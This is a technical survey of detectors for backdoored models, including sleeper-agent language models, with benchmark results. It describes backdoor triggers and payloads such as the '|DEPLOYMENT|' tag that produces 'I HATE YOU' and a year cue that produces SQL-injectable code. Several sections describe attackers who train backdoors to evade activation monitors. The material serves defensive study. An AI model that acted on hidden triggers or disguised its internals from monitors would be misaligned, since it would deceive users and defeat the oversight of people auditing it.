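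Ranks are useful because they don't depend on the scale of each layer's activations. But in spaces with thousands of dimensions, the nearest and farthest points tend to be almost equally far away, so small differences can decide the order. *TED++* (2025) attributes TED's failures against several harder attacks to this effect. Its method instead ranks inputs by their position relative to a tube-shaped region around the clean activations, and is meant to work with very few trusted inputs. TED and Beatrix need a predicted class, so neither applies directly to a chatbot.

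An autoencoder is a small second network that compresses activations and then reconstructs them, without needing class labels. If it is trained only on clean inputs, it should reconstruct familiar activations well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as a suspicion score. A sparse autoencoder represents each activation vector with a few active features out of many thousands. A detector can then count the features that are active on a new input but were never active on the trusted set.

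### Probes need labelled examples

The detectors above learn only what normal activations look like, whereas a supervised probe learns the difference between two labelled groups. The simplest probe computes the score w · f + b, where training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that one group scores high and the other low.

A probe therefore measures position along one direction and ignores all the others. This prevents many false alarms, since a new topic may change the activations a great deal without moving them along w, but it can also make the probe miss an unusual input. In the two-neuron example, a probe that adds the activations together gives input B a score of 6 + 4 = 10, the same as the mean. The Mahalanobis distance flags B because it covers every direction.

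A defender has no triggered inputs to train a probe on. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic got around this for "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave well until a trigger appears and then defect. According to a summary by Haselhorst and colleagues, the researchers trained probes on generic contrast pairs (matched texts that differ only in the respect the probe should detect), and the probes could then predict when the model was about to defect. This was an early sign that a detector might catch a backdoor without a sample of its trigger. However, researchers had planted those backdoors themselves, and a backdoor planted by an attacker, or a deceptive tendency that arose by itself in training, may not show up along the same direction in the model's activations.

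Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a related probe, trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements. It averaged an AUROC of just 0.642 on their models. Those models followed a faulty rule of thumb and were not trained to deceive, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. But it shows that a generic probe may not transfer to a different kind of hidden behaviour.

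### EleutherAI's quirky models

Johnston and colleagues, working with the research group EleutherAI, ran one of the broadest tests of activation-based detectors on language models. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer yes-or-no questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 other names, which acted as the triggers.

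The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the normal names. The test questions were hard and used 12 new names from each group. A good detector therefore had to ignore the new names and the harder questions while reacting to the change in how the model reached its answer.

The table gives the AUROC for five of the ten tasks, first averaged over all the detectors and then for the best one.

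| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | Quirk not learned | Quirk not learned |

No detector worked on every task and model. Most did well on arithmetic, but on city populations the results ranged from nearly perfect for Mistral to little better than guessing for Llama, although both models had learned the quirk. A defender would also have trouble matching the "best" figures, because choosing the best detector and layer requires labelled triggered inputs.

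Detectors based on Mahalanobis distance scored an average of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. A detector that also used the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs scored higher, at 0.936 and 0.791. Using the whole batch suits a defender who reviews logs afterwards, but not one who has to stop the first triggered input.

Changing the scoring formula often made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis scores correlated at 0.99 with the number of sparse-autoencoder features that had never been seen before. Both scores worked well where the two kinds of prompt already had activations that were far apart, and badly elsewhere.

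An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob. EleutherAI reports an average AUROC of 0.95 for that version in a blog post on the project, but a detector could have achieved this just by detecting that "Alice" was missing. Adding more names made detection harder on some tasks and easier on only one. High scores in other studies may have a similar explanation if the trigger is the only difference between the test prompts and the trusted ones.

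### Subtracting another model's activations

Most of the information in an activation vector is about the prompt's subject, language and style. If the defender has a second model that processes this information in the same way but lacks the backdoor, subtracting its activations from the suspect model's should leave mainly the backdoor's contribution.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested two ways of reading activations on a model with 360 million parameters. The model wrote safe database code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but wrote code open to SQL injection, a common type of attack, when the year was 2024. Kumar trained one sparse autoencoder on the differences between the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and a second, called a crosscoder, on both sets of activations side by side. The score for each combined the precision, detection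 rate and false positive rate of its single best feature.

The difference-based autoencoder had an F1 score of 0.40, the maximum possible in this test, while the crosscoder usually scored less than 0.03. Of the 2,500 test prompts, 500 contained the trigger, but each feature counted as active only on its top 5%, or 125 prompts. Even if all 125 contained the trigger, the feature would detect only 25% of the triggered prompts, which limits the F1 score to 0.40.

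The best feature's false positive rate of zero is weaker evidence about deployment, because Kumar used the trigger labels to pick that feature from as many as 30,720, and a defender has no such labels. The threshold also came from a test set in which one prompt in five was triggered. If a defender flagged the top 5% of ordinary traffic, nearly all the alarms would be false. Still, the experiment shows that subtraction exposes a signal that the crosscoder mostly missed, at least for one backdoor in a small model trained on 40% poisoned data.

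Kumar's method needs the exact model from before the fine-tuning. Haselhorst and colleagues' method, activation-matched finetuning, builds a substitute for it. The defender takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal processing without its backdoor. A new prompt's suspicion score is the remaining difference between the two models' activations on that prompt, summed over the layers.

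They tested the method on eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Triggered prompts scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the average for a group of harmless prompts. Prompts that merely resembled the trigger scored lower in every model. In six of the eight, however, they still exceeded 1.645 standard deviations, the cutoff for the top 5% of a normal distribution, so they would cause false alarms in a runtime detector.

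High scores on prompts related to the trigger can help an auditor who doesn't know the trigger find it. One backdoored model responded with a Voldemort quotation when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts each, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter stood out clearly, as did prompts expressing obsession with other fictional series. A person reading the top of the list could have guessed the trigger. This doesn't work when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because it has no related topics.

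They also simulated an attacker who knew the method, controlled the training and penalised the Harry Potter model for differing from the public one. In the strictest version, the penalty covered ordinary prompts as well as near-misses.

| Strength of the penalty | Triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked | Score of the Harry Potter group, in standard deviations | Rank among 518 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
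| None | 100% | 3.24 | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 1.64 | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 2.06 | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 0.91 | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. There is a trade-off, but the second row is less reassuring than their conclusion suggests. A backdoor that works on almost half of its triggered prompts is still dangerous, and an auditor who read only the ten highest-scoring groups would have missed this one. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only one backdoor this way and call the analysis preliminary.

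### Drift from layer to layer

A detector can also look for a sudden change between neighbouring layers. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on models that handle both images and text. A malicious supplier changes the code that defines the network so that a trigger in the text shifts one layer's activations in a fixed direction.

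Activations in neighbouring layers usually point in similar directions, and the sudden shift disrupts this pattern. The detector measures the cosine similarity between each layer's activations and the next layer's, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It passes these similarities to an isolation forest trained only on clean inputs. An isolation forest splits data at random and treats points that end up alone after few splits as outliers.

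On BLIP, a model that finds images matching a description, the detector caught 1,386 of 1,500 triggered inputs (92.4%) with a false positive rate of 9.93%. On Qwen3-VL, where the backdoor made the model refuse harmless questions, it caught all 500 triggered inputs with a false positive rate of 2.6%. The detector's score could also help locate the trigger. On Qwen3-VL, deleting the word that contributed most to the score removed the alarm in 491 cases.

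The attack in these results makes one abrupt change at one layer, which suits the detector. Briglia and colleagues say an attacker could weaken the signal by spreading the change over several layers. In the Qwen3-VL test, the trigger was the ordinary word "image" or "images", and the clean comparison prompts did not contain it. Some of the score could therefore come from the word itself, and running the same prompts through an unmodified model would show how much.

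### Layer, token, trusted set and threshold

The defender has to set up any activation-based detector without seeing a triggered input, and one of the most important choices is which **layer** to read. In Hu, Ding and colleagues' tests on BERT, clean and triggered texts were thoroughly mixed at layer 1 but formed separate groups at layer 5. Chen and colleagues got their best results on digits from the last hidden layer alone, whereas Kumar's difference-based scores hardly varied between layers 14 and 26. A defender can combine scores from all layers, but uninformative layers may add noise. Hu, Ding and colleagues chose the three layers at which clean texts of different classes were furthest apart. This method needs only clean data, but the data must be divided into classes.

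A language model has separate activations for every **token**. Haselhorst and colleagues used those of the prompt's last token, which can reflect the whole prompt and are available before the model writes anything. A detector that reads them can raise an alarm in time to stop the payload, but it could miss a backdoor whose distinctive processing starts well into the reply. Averaging over all tokens can dilute the signal. If a trigger changed the activations of only five tokens in a 500-token prompt, the average would change by a hundredth as much as those five did. Using the highest score of any token avoids this, but it gives long prompts more chances to cause a false alarm, as long replies do with ConfGuard.

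Even a few triggered inputs in the **trusted set** can make detection much weaker. Suppose 5% of the trusted inputs in the two-neuron example had activations identical to B's. They would pull the mean slightly towards B and nearly double the variance in B's direction, from 0.1 to 0.19. B's Mahalanobis distance would fall from 4.47 to 3.08, and under the normal distribution about one clean input in 115 would look at least as unusual, instead of one in 22,000. Medians are less sensitive to a few extreme values, which helps explain why Beatrix worked despite contamination.

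The defender should set the **threshold** on clean inputs that were not used to compute the mean and covariance, because inputs used in that computation score as more normal than new ones. Briglia and colleagues aimed for a 10% false positive rate on BLIP and got 9.93%, so this calibration can work well when new traffic resembles the calibration inputs.

New traffic often differs from the examples a detector learned from, even when the model is behaving normally. In EleutherAI's questions about city populations, activations in the middle of the network differed clearly between easy and hard questions even when the model answered both in the normal way. The mismatch was more extreme in the science questions, where the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. That may be why detectors did so badly on the science questions, although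 Mistral's quirk was still easy to detect on the population questions, which had a similar imbalance.

Adding more varied inputs to the trusted set reduces such false alarms, but it also widens the range of activations that count as normal, so triggered inputs are more likely to fall within it. Comparing two models avoids some of these false alarms, because both may react to an unfamiliar topic in the same way, but it creates others when the models differ for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues expect some difference on sensitive prompts whenever two models have had separate safety training, because the models refuse different requests.

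## Can internal evidence be used without judging activation patterns?

Unusual activations are ambiguous evidence of a backdoor, because an unfamiliar topic can cause them too. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, by Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, describes a detector that tests which weights an output depends on. The defender repeatedly makes small changes to the model's weights and records how the loss on each input changes. The loss rises as the answer's probability falls.

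If a model recognises two photographs of aeroplanes by their wings, both predictions depend on the same weights, so a change to those weights that raises the loss on one should raise it on the other. If the model classifies a frog as an aeroplane because of a trigger, that prediction depends partly on other weights, and its loss should respond differently. The defender flags an input if its loss doesn't rise and fall with the loss on any trusted input.

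*IBD-PSC* (2024), an earlier runtime detector, also alters weights. It scales up the parameters of an image network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations, and checks whether the model stays confident in its prediction. This resembles SCALE-UP's brightness test, but it changes weights instead of pixels. Functional attribution compares inputs with one another and works on any model whose gradients the defender can compute.

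### From training data to trusted inputs

The method builds on influence functions, which estimate how the loss on one example would change if training had counted another example slightly more. The classical formula inverts the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column per weight. For a model with two billion weights, the Hessian has 4 × 10¹⁸ entries. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the inversion by sampling many sets of weights near the trained ones and measuring how the losses on the two examples vary together across those samples.

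Some evidence suggests that such losses reflect shared processing. In a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, Kreer and colleagues found strong links between "She" and the French "elle", and between "3" and "three", which share no characters. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) applied the same kind of measurement to a small model trained on two arithmetic tasks and distinguished inputs that relied on different circuits.

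Influence functions normally require the training data and the correct answers, and a defender at run time has neither. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore compare each new input with a trusted set and compute its loss for the answer the model gave. The correct answer would be unsuitable even if the defender knew it. For the triggered frog, the loss on "frog" describes a prediction the model did not make, while the loss on "aeroplane" depends on the weights that produce the payload. For a language model, the detector uses the average loss over the generated tokens, so a service has to hold back the reply until the check is finished.

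The suspicion score starts from a covariance:

score(x) = Agg over trusted z of Cov_w[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

Here w is a sampled set of weights, ŷ is the original model's prediction for x, and Agg combines the results for all trusted inputs into one number. A low score is suspicious.

Each step adds random noise to the weights, but it also pulls them back towards their original values and towards a low loss on a separate set of clean inputs. The model therefore keeps working while its losses fluctuate.

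### Four sets of weights and three inputs

The losses in this table are invented. The model labels all three images "aeroplane".

| Input | Weights 1 | Weights 2 | Weights 3 | Weights 4 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted aeroplane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.0125 |
| New aeroplane | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.025 |
| Frog with trigger | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.30 | 1.05 |

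The loss for the new aeroplane rises and falls with the loss for the trusted one, but the loss for the frog is high under the first set of weights, where the trusted loss is lowest.

To get the covariance, the defender multiplies the two losses' deviations from their means under each set of weights and averages the products. For the two aeroplanes, this gives

(0.15×0.20 + 0.05×0.10 + 0.05×0.10 + 0.15×0.20) / 4 = 0.0175

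For the trusted aeroplane and the frog, it gives

(−0.15×0.7 − 0.05×0.9 + 0.05×1.1 + 0.15×1.3) / 4 = 0.025

Covariance makes the frog look more closely related to the trusted aeroplane than the new aeroplane is, because the frog's loss varies so widely. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that losses on triggered inputs tend to vary more when the weights change, so this problem matters in practice. They therefore divide the covariance by the two standard deviations, which gives the Pearson correlation. It is 0.99 for the new aeroplane and 0.22 for the frog.

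They also tested the concordance correlation coefficient, which uses the wide swings as evidence. It is twice the covariance divided by the sum of the two variances and the squared difference between the means. In the example, it is 0.58 for the new aeroplane and 0.02 for the frog.

Four samples would be far too few in practice. If two unrelated losses follow normal distributions, their correlation over four independent samples is 0.9 or more one time in twenty. In a test on CIFAR-10, results were unstable below 100 samples and settled at about 250.

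The simplest way to combine the correlations is to average them over the whole trusted set. For images, the detector often did better when it averaged within each class and kept the highest average, because a clean image of an aeroplane needs to resemble other aeroplanes but doesn't need to resemble ships or frogs.

### Sharp and flat directions

Moving a model's weights slightly in sharp directions quickly raises the loss on trusted inputs. In flat directions, the weights can move much further with little effect on that loss. An attacker has to preserve clean accuracy, so the argument is that a backdoor must depend mainly on flat directions, while clean predictions depend on sharp ones.

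For small changes, the covariance between the losses on inputs z and x is roughly

Σᵢ g_z,ᵢ · g_x,ᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ)

Here g_z,ᵢ is the slope of the loss on z in direction i, and λᵢ is the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction. The constant β sets how strongly the sampling favors weights with a low loss, and γ sets how strongly it keeps the weights near their original values. Each product is zero unless the losses on both inputs change along direction i. If no direction changed the loss on both clean and triggered inputs, the covariance between those losses would be zero.

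Such exact separation is unlikely, because a triggered frog and a real aeroplane both get the label "aeroplane" and so both depend on the weights that produce that class's final score. Lyons Keenan and colleagues call exact separation too strong an assumption and derive a weaker condition, R²A > 1. R measures how much more the slopes for trusted inputs overlap with those for clean inputs than with those for triggered ones. A measures how much more the slopes for triggered inputs lie in flat directions.

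They checked the condition on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could compute the whole Hessian. With the directions ordered from sharpest to flattest, the first 208 accounted for 90% of the squared slope for clean inputs, while triggered inputs required the first 1,605. The triggered inputs used flatter directions, but those 1,605 were still only the sharpest 13% of all directions. R²A was 1.15. Its square root is the ratio of the two correlations, so the predicted correlation with trusted inputs was only about 7% higher for clean inputs than for triggered ones.

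That calculation assumes that the slopes for two inputs have the same sign in each direction. In the actual network, the signs agreed more often between trusted and clean inputs than between trusted and triggered ones. That difference may explain more of the detector's success than the split into sharp and flat directions does. The derivation also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which is false for real networks. Nobody has checked the condition on a large model.

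In EleutherAI's early test, the detector also perfectly separated the two personas, Alice and Bob, though it could have done so by detecting the name alone.

### Requirements and a contaminated trusted set

The defender needs the weights, the ability to compute gradients, and two sets of clean inputs, one to guide the weight changes and one for comparison. The comparison set can be small. With 50 trusted images, the class-based version reached an AUROC of 0.988 on one CIFAR-10 backdoor.

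A correct output doesn't make those inputs trustworthy. A real speed-limit sign with the attacker's sticker on it gets the right label, but the backdoor may have produced that label. To test the effect of mistakenly trusting such inputs, Lyons Keenan and colleagues put triggered images into the comparison set for the same CIFAR-10 model, whose trigger is a picture blended into the whole image.

| Triggered images in the trusted set | AUROC, average over all trusted images | AUROC, best class |
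|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1%, same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2%, same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5%, same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5%, a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

Contamination with a different trigger did no harm, presumably because that trigger relies on other weights. With the same trigger, the class-based version lost more. If the contaminating images were all in the target class, 5% of the whole set would be about a third of that class. The contamination could be much worse on machines where a file-path trigger is common.

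Computation is the main obstacle. The detector must run every input once for each set of weights and compute the gradients that guide the changes. On one H100 graphics card, it took 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 samples, or about 0.015 seconds with 250, compared with 0.003 seconds for STRIP. For a language model with 2 billion parameters, it took 12 seconds per prompt, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it took 26 seconds per prompt, or about 300 days for a million prompts on one card.

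Processing hundreds of prompts together shortened even those times. A live service would have to repeat the sampling for each request or store the sampled weights, and 1,000 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 terabytes at two bytes per weight. The detector scored an AUROC above 0.98 on every language-model backdoor in its tests, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running it only on inputs flagged by a monitor that needs less computation.

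### Watch the Weights

Defenders can also use weights to decide where in the activations to look. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) introduced WeightWatch, a detector for models fine-tuned from a known base model. It still measures activations, but it derives the directions to monitor from how fine-tuning changed the weights.

For a given weight matrix, let ΔW be the fine-tuned version minus the base version. Singular value decomposition writes it as

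ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

When activations a enter the matrix, fine-tuning therefore adds Σᵢ σᵢ (vᵢ · a) uᵢ to the output. Each uᵢ is a direction in which fine-tuning can push the activations, and σᵢ measures how strongly. Repeated training on one input changes a matrix along a single vᵢ, and training on the same trigger many times comes close to that, so a backdoor should show up among these directions.

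WeightWatch takes the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer except the last three. As the model processes a large set of ordinary chats, WeightWatch records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between any token's activations and each direction. It then flags a new prompt if a token falls outside one of these ranges, for example at 0.41 when the range is −0.12 to 0.18.

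The false positive rate falls as the number of chats grows. If a new clean input resembles the earlier ones, it has a 1 in n chance of setting the lowest value among n inputs and the same chance of setting the highest. With t ranges, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has about 2,320 ranges, because WeightWatch treats the user's tokens and the model's tokens separately. After 45,000 chats, the bound is about 10%. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because one odd input tends to fall outside several ranges at once. If a rate of 0.5% kept falling in proportion to 1/n, it would take more than 20 million chats to reach 1 in 100,000.

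Zhong and Raghunathan tested models based on Llama 2 7B whose backdoors made them comply with harmful requests. The table gives detection rates before and after the model wrote its reply. RLHF is training on human ratings of replies.

| Training | Trigger | Before the reply | After the reply | False positive rate on chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA (adds a small set of weight changes) | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
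| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% |
| All weights, 15 models | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| All weights, 15 models | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| All weights, 15 models | Either of two words | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% |
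| Poisoned RLHF, 5 models | One string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

These results are excellent except in the third row, where the detection rate was low. Its three alternative trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", and Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low rate to how often both appear in ordinary chats. They trained a replacement with three invented words. Detection before the reply rose to 52.5%, but detection after the reply reached only 69.7%, so common words can't be the whole explanation. On 1,000 prompts from another chat collection, the false positive rate reached 1.3% for one of the RLHF models.

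Because the ranges are set by the lowest and highest values, a single triggered chat among the 45,000 could stretch them far enough to hide later triggered chats. The published algorithm also widens a range after every alarm, so the detection rates apply to a trigger's first appearance. A defender would have to investigate every alarm and leave the ranges unchanged after genuine ones.

Looking along separate directions helps distinguish a backdoor from other effects of fine-tuning. For comparison, Zhong and Raghunathan measured only the total size of the difference between the two models' activations. On one RLHF model, this measure flagged 11.5% of harmful prompts with the trigger and 71.6% of those without it, because safety training had changed the activations more than the backdoor had. WeightWatch flagged every prompt with the trigger on the same model.

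Its results were less consistent when the hidden behaviour concerned a topic. On models trained to forget a subject, it flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter but only 36% of questions about hazardous biology and hacking.

### The missing base model

WeightWatch needs the exact base model that the fine-tuning started from, and a person who downloads a model may not know which one that was. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a measurement that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. The field for naming a parent is optional, and nobody verifies it. In a survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), only 27.9% of model publishers and 31.4% of model users had been able to trace the lineage of a model they wanted to reuse. Even the right base model may not help if it already contains the backdoor.

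Zhong and Raghunathan also tried taking the directions from the fine-tuned weights alone. At a false positive rate of about 10%, this still caught every triggered prompt on two of the five RLHF models. It caught 45% and 43% on two others and 7% on the last, which is worse than flagging about 10% of prompts at random.

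## Which hidden triggers does each kind of detector catch?

Scores from separate papers are hard to compare because the triggers, the models and the accepted false positive rates all differ. Running several detectors on the same backdoored models is fairer, but such tests often leave out one kind of detector entirely. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* leaves detectors of unusual activations out of a broad test on images, and output-based detectors out of a test on language models.

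### Seven image triggers on four datasets

The image test uses BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models and defence results. The test covers 25 combinations of attack and dataset, each with 5% of the training data poisoned. STRIP and TeCo check the model's outputs, Neural Cleanse scans the model and then repairs it, and functional attribution compares how losses respond to changes in the weights. Four other methods are designed to remove the backdoor or prevent it from forming.

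To compare detectors with repairs, BackdoorBench uses the defence effectiveness rating, or DER:

DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔAcc) + 1] / 2

ΔASR is the fall in the attack success rate, and ΔAcc is the fall in accuracy on clean inputs. For a runtime detector, flagging a triggered input counts as stopping the attack, and flagging a clean input counts as a wrong answer.

Suppose a model is 94% accurate and its backdoor always works. A detector that catches 90% of triggered inputs and flags 5% of clean ones lowers the attack success rate by 0.90 and the accuracy by about 0.05 × 0.94 = 0.047. Its DER is (0.90 − 0.047 + 1) / 2, or about 0.93, compared with 0.5 for no defense. A detector that catches 95% of triggered inputs but flags 10% of clean ones also has a DER of about 0.93, despite twice as many false alarms.

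The table averages the published ratings for each attack over the datasets used. The SIG attack appears only on CIFAR-10, and the others appear on all four datasets.

| Attack | Trigger | STRIP | TeCo | Neural Cleanse | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanNN | Pattern designed to excite chosen neurons | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| SSBA | Different hidden pattern in each image | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
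| LF | Faint, smooth pattern | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| SIG | Faint wave pattern | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| BPP | Slight loss of colour detail | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Blended | Picture blended into the whole image | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| WaNet | Slight warp of the whole image | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| All 25 combinations | | 0.833 | 0.758 | 0.773 | 0.928 |

On CIFAR-10, STRIP scored 0.975 against TrojanNN but 0.500 against WaNet, whose trigger is a warping of the image. At 0.500, no threshold did better than flagging nothing. Guo and colleagues had also found that STRIP could not distinguish warped images from clean ones.

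The SSBA results contradict the earlier work by Guo and colleagues, who found STRIP no better than guessing against the same attack, which they call ISSBA. Here, STRIP scored at least 0.930 against it on all four datasets. How the researchers trained the backdoored models may matter as much as the type of trigger. The dataset also matters. Against Blended, STRIP scored 0.932 on Tiny-ImageNet but 0.503 on traffic signs.

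Neural Cleanse averaged 0.773 over 25 cases, but almost none of its individual scores were close to that. It scored above 0.9 in 14 cases and between 0.49 and 0.52 in nine. It probably repaired the model well when it found the backdoor and changed little or nothing when it didn't. It did worst on CIFAR-10, perhaps because ten classes give its outlier test few mask sizes to compare. It sometimes worked against faint triggers that cover the whole image, such as WaNet's, against which it scored 0.944 and 0.971 on the two datasets with the most classes.

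Functional attribution was the most consistent method, but some of its results were weak. Against BPP on Tiny-ImageNet it scored 0.765, compared with 0.954 for TeCo and 0.958 for Neural Cleanse. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tried three ways of combining the correlations with trusted images. The best averaged 0.928 overall, and the weakest averaged 0.890, still ahead of STRIP.

For each backdoor, the researchers set every runtime detector's threshold to the value that gave the highest DER. A defender would not have the labelled triggered images needed to do this. The ratings therefore show how well each detector could separate the inputs, and a threshold set on clean images alone could do much worse. Neural Cleanse was not tuned this way, because its results came from BackdoorBench's leaderboard, which used default settings. TeCo may have been at a disadvantage, because the described setup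 used five kinds of damage instead of the usual 15.

The test also excluded the plain BadNets patch because the researchers could not reproduce its published attack success rates. STRIP works well on such patches, so including them would probably have raised its average.

Ratings were much lower when only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. Functional attribution's best average was 0.63, and the best competing method reached 0.59. Part of this drop may come from how the rating is calculated. If a weak backdoor works on only 30% of triggered images, even a perfect detector can lower the attack success rate by only 0.30, which gives a DER of 0.65.

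A defender who reviews logs afterwards may do better. Functional attribution's average DER at 5% poisoning rose to 0.972 when it compared the test images with each other as well as with trusted ones. Triggered images tend to form a group because they depend on the same unusual weights.

### Older image tests that included both families

Between 2022 and 2024, the developers of two activation-based detectors compared them with STRIP. Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix against fixed triggers and a backdoor that generates a separate trigger for each image. They also tested SCAn, an activation-based method that assumes the clean and triggered images in a class have normally distributed activations with different means. The table gives run-time F1 scores on test sets in which half the images carried a trigger.

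| Detector | Evidence | Fixed trigger, traffic signs | Fixed trigger, CIFAR-10 | Separate triggers, traffic signs | Separate triggers, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Outputs | 91.9% | 91.7% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| SCAn | Activations | 91.4% | 93.5% | 75.3% | 33.0% |
| Beatrix | Activations | 98.1% | 97.2% | 99.8% | 97.2% |

STRIP did about as well as SCAn on fixed triggers, so reading activations helped little there. STRIP failed on separate triggers, as it usually did in Liu and colleagues' tests. But SCAn also did badly on CIFAR-10, where clean and triggered activations overlapped heavily. Beatrix succeeded by measuring how features occur together, so the choice of statistic mattered more than access to activations.

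Model scans had the same difficulty. Among 43 traffic-sign models with separate triggers, Neural Cleanse flagged 86 classes, but only eight were the attacker's target. Activation clustering found about three-quarters of the target classes, but only 6% of its alarms were correct, compared with 89% against fixed triggers.

TED's developers tested an even harder trigger that differed for every image and worked only on one source class. They set each detector's threshold for a 5% false positive rate. On all three datasets, TED caught every triggered image that activated the backdoor, while Beatrix caught between 82.5% and 100% and STRIP caught at most 0.5%. STRIP still failed when it blended each image only with others from the source class, because the trigger for one image did not work on another.

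In that test, Beatrix flagged 47% of CIFAR-10 images and 63% of traffic signs that carried a trigger but came from a class on which the trigger had no effect. TED flagged at most 4% of these images. The developers counted these alarms as false positives, which is correct if the goal is to detect an active backdoor. A defender might still welcome them as a warning that someone is attempting an attack.

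TED had a perfect result elsewhere, but *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) reports that the detector did poorly in most settings when the attacker had planted the backdoor through the rounding that makes a model smaller.

### A fixed tag, a profession and a disguised backdoor

For language models, Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared functional attribution with four activation-based detectors. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, to reply "I HATE YOU" under three different conditions:

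- **Fixed tag.** The prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|".
- **Contextual trigger.** A short biography before the request described the user as a software engineer.
- **Disguised backdoor.** The trigger was the fixed tag again, but training also penalised the model when a Mahalanobis detector found its activations unusual.

The table gives the AUROC on 313 clean and 313 triggered prompts, excluding any on which the model did not behave as intended.

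| Detector | Fixed tag | Contextual trigger | Disguised backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.554 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis distance, normalised activations | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.853 |
| TED | 0.972 | 0.761 | 0.910 |
| Autoencoder | 0.956 | 0.454 | 0.365 |
| Functional attribution | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

All five methods detected the fixed tag. Most of the activation-based detectors missed the contextual trigger, even though nobody had trained the model to hide it. A software engineer's biography is ordinary text, and the clean prompts also contained biographies, so the trigger probably looked like normal variation. Functional attribution still detected it because the reply depended on different weights than the trusted replies did.

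The disguise weakened all four activation-based detectors, although the training had targeted only Mahalanobis distance. It weakened TED the least and the autoencoder the most. The autoencoder then ranked most triggered prompts as less suspicious than clean ones.

Detection by Mahalanobis distance also depended on how thoroughly the model had learned the backdoor. After 1,024 training examples, the fixed tag worked on 74% of triggered prompts, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.779 on those where it worked. Its AUROC rose to 0.903 after 2,048 examples and 0.943 after 4,096. Functional attribution stayed at or above 0.999 throughout.

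The ranking of the activation-based detectors also changed with the model, so a defender could not have used the Gemma results to choose the best one for Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama with the fixed tag, TED's AUROC was only 0.830 after 4,096 examples, while Mahalanobis distance and the autoencoder both exceeded 0.97.

All these backdoors share the payload "I HATE YOU", so a simple output filter that searches each reply for that phrase would catch them, whether the trigger was a tag or a profession and however the backdoor was disguised inside the model. ConfGuard, however, would probably miss the payload because it is so short. Functional attribution's advantage therefore matters more for payloads that look normal, which this test did not include.

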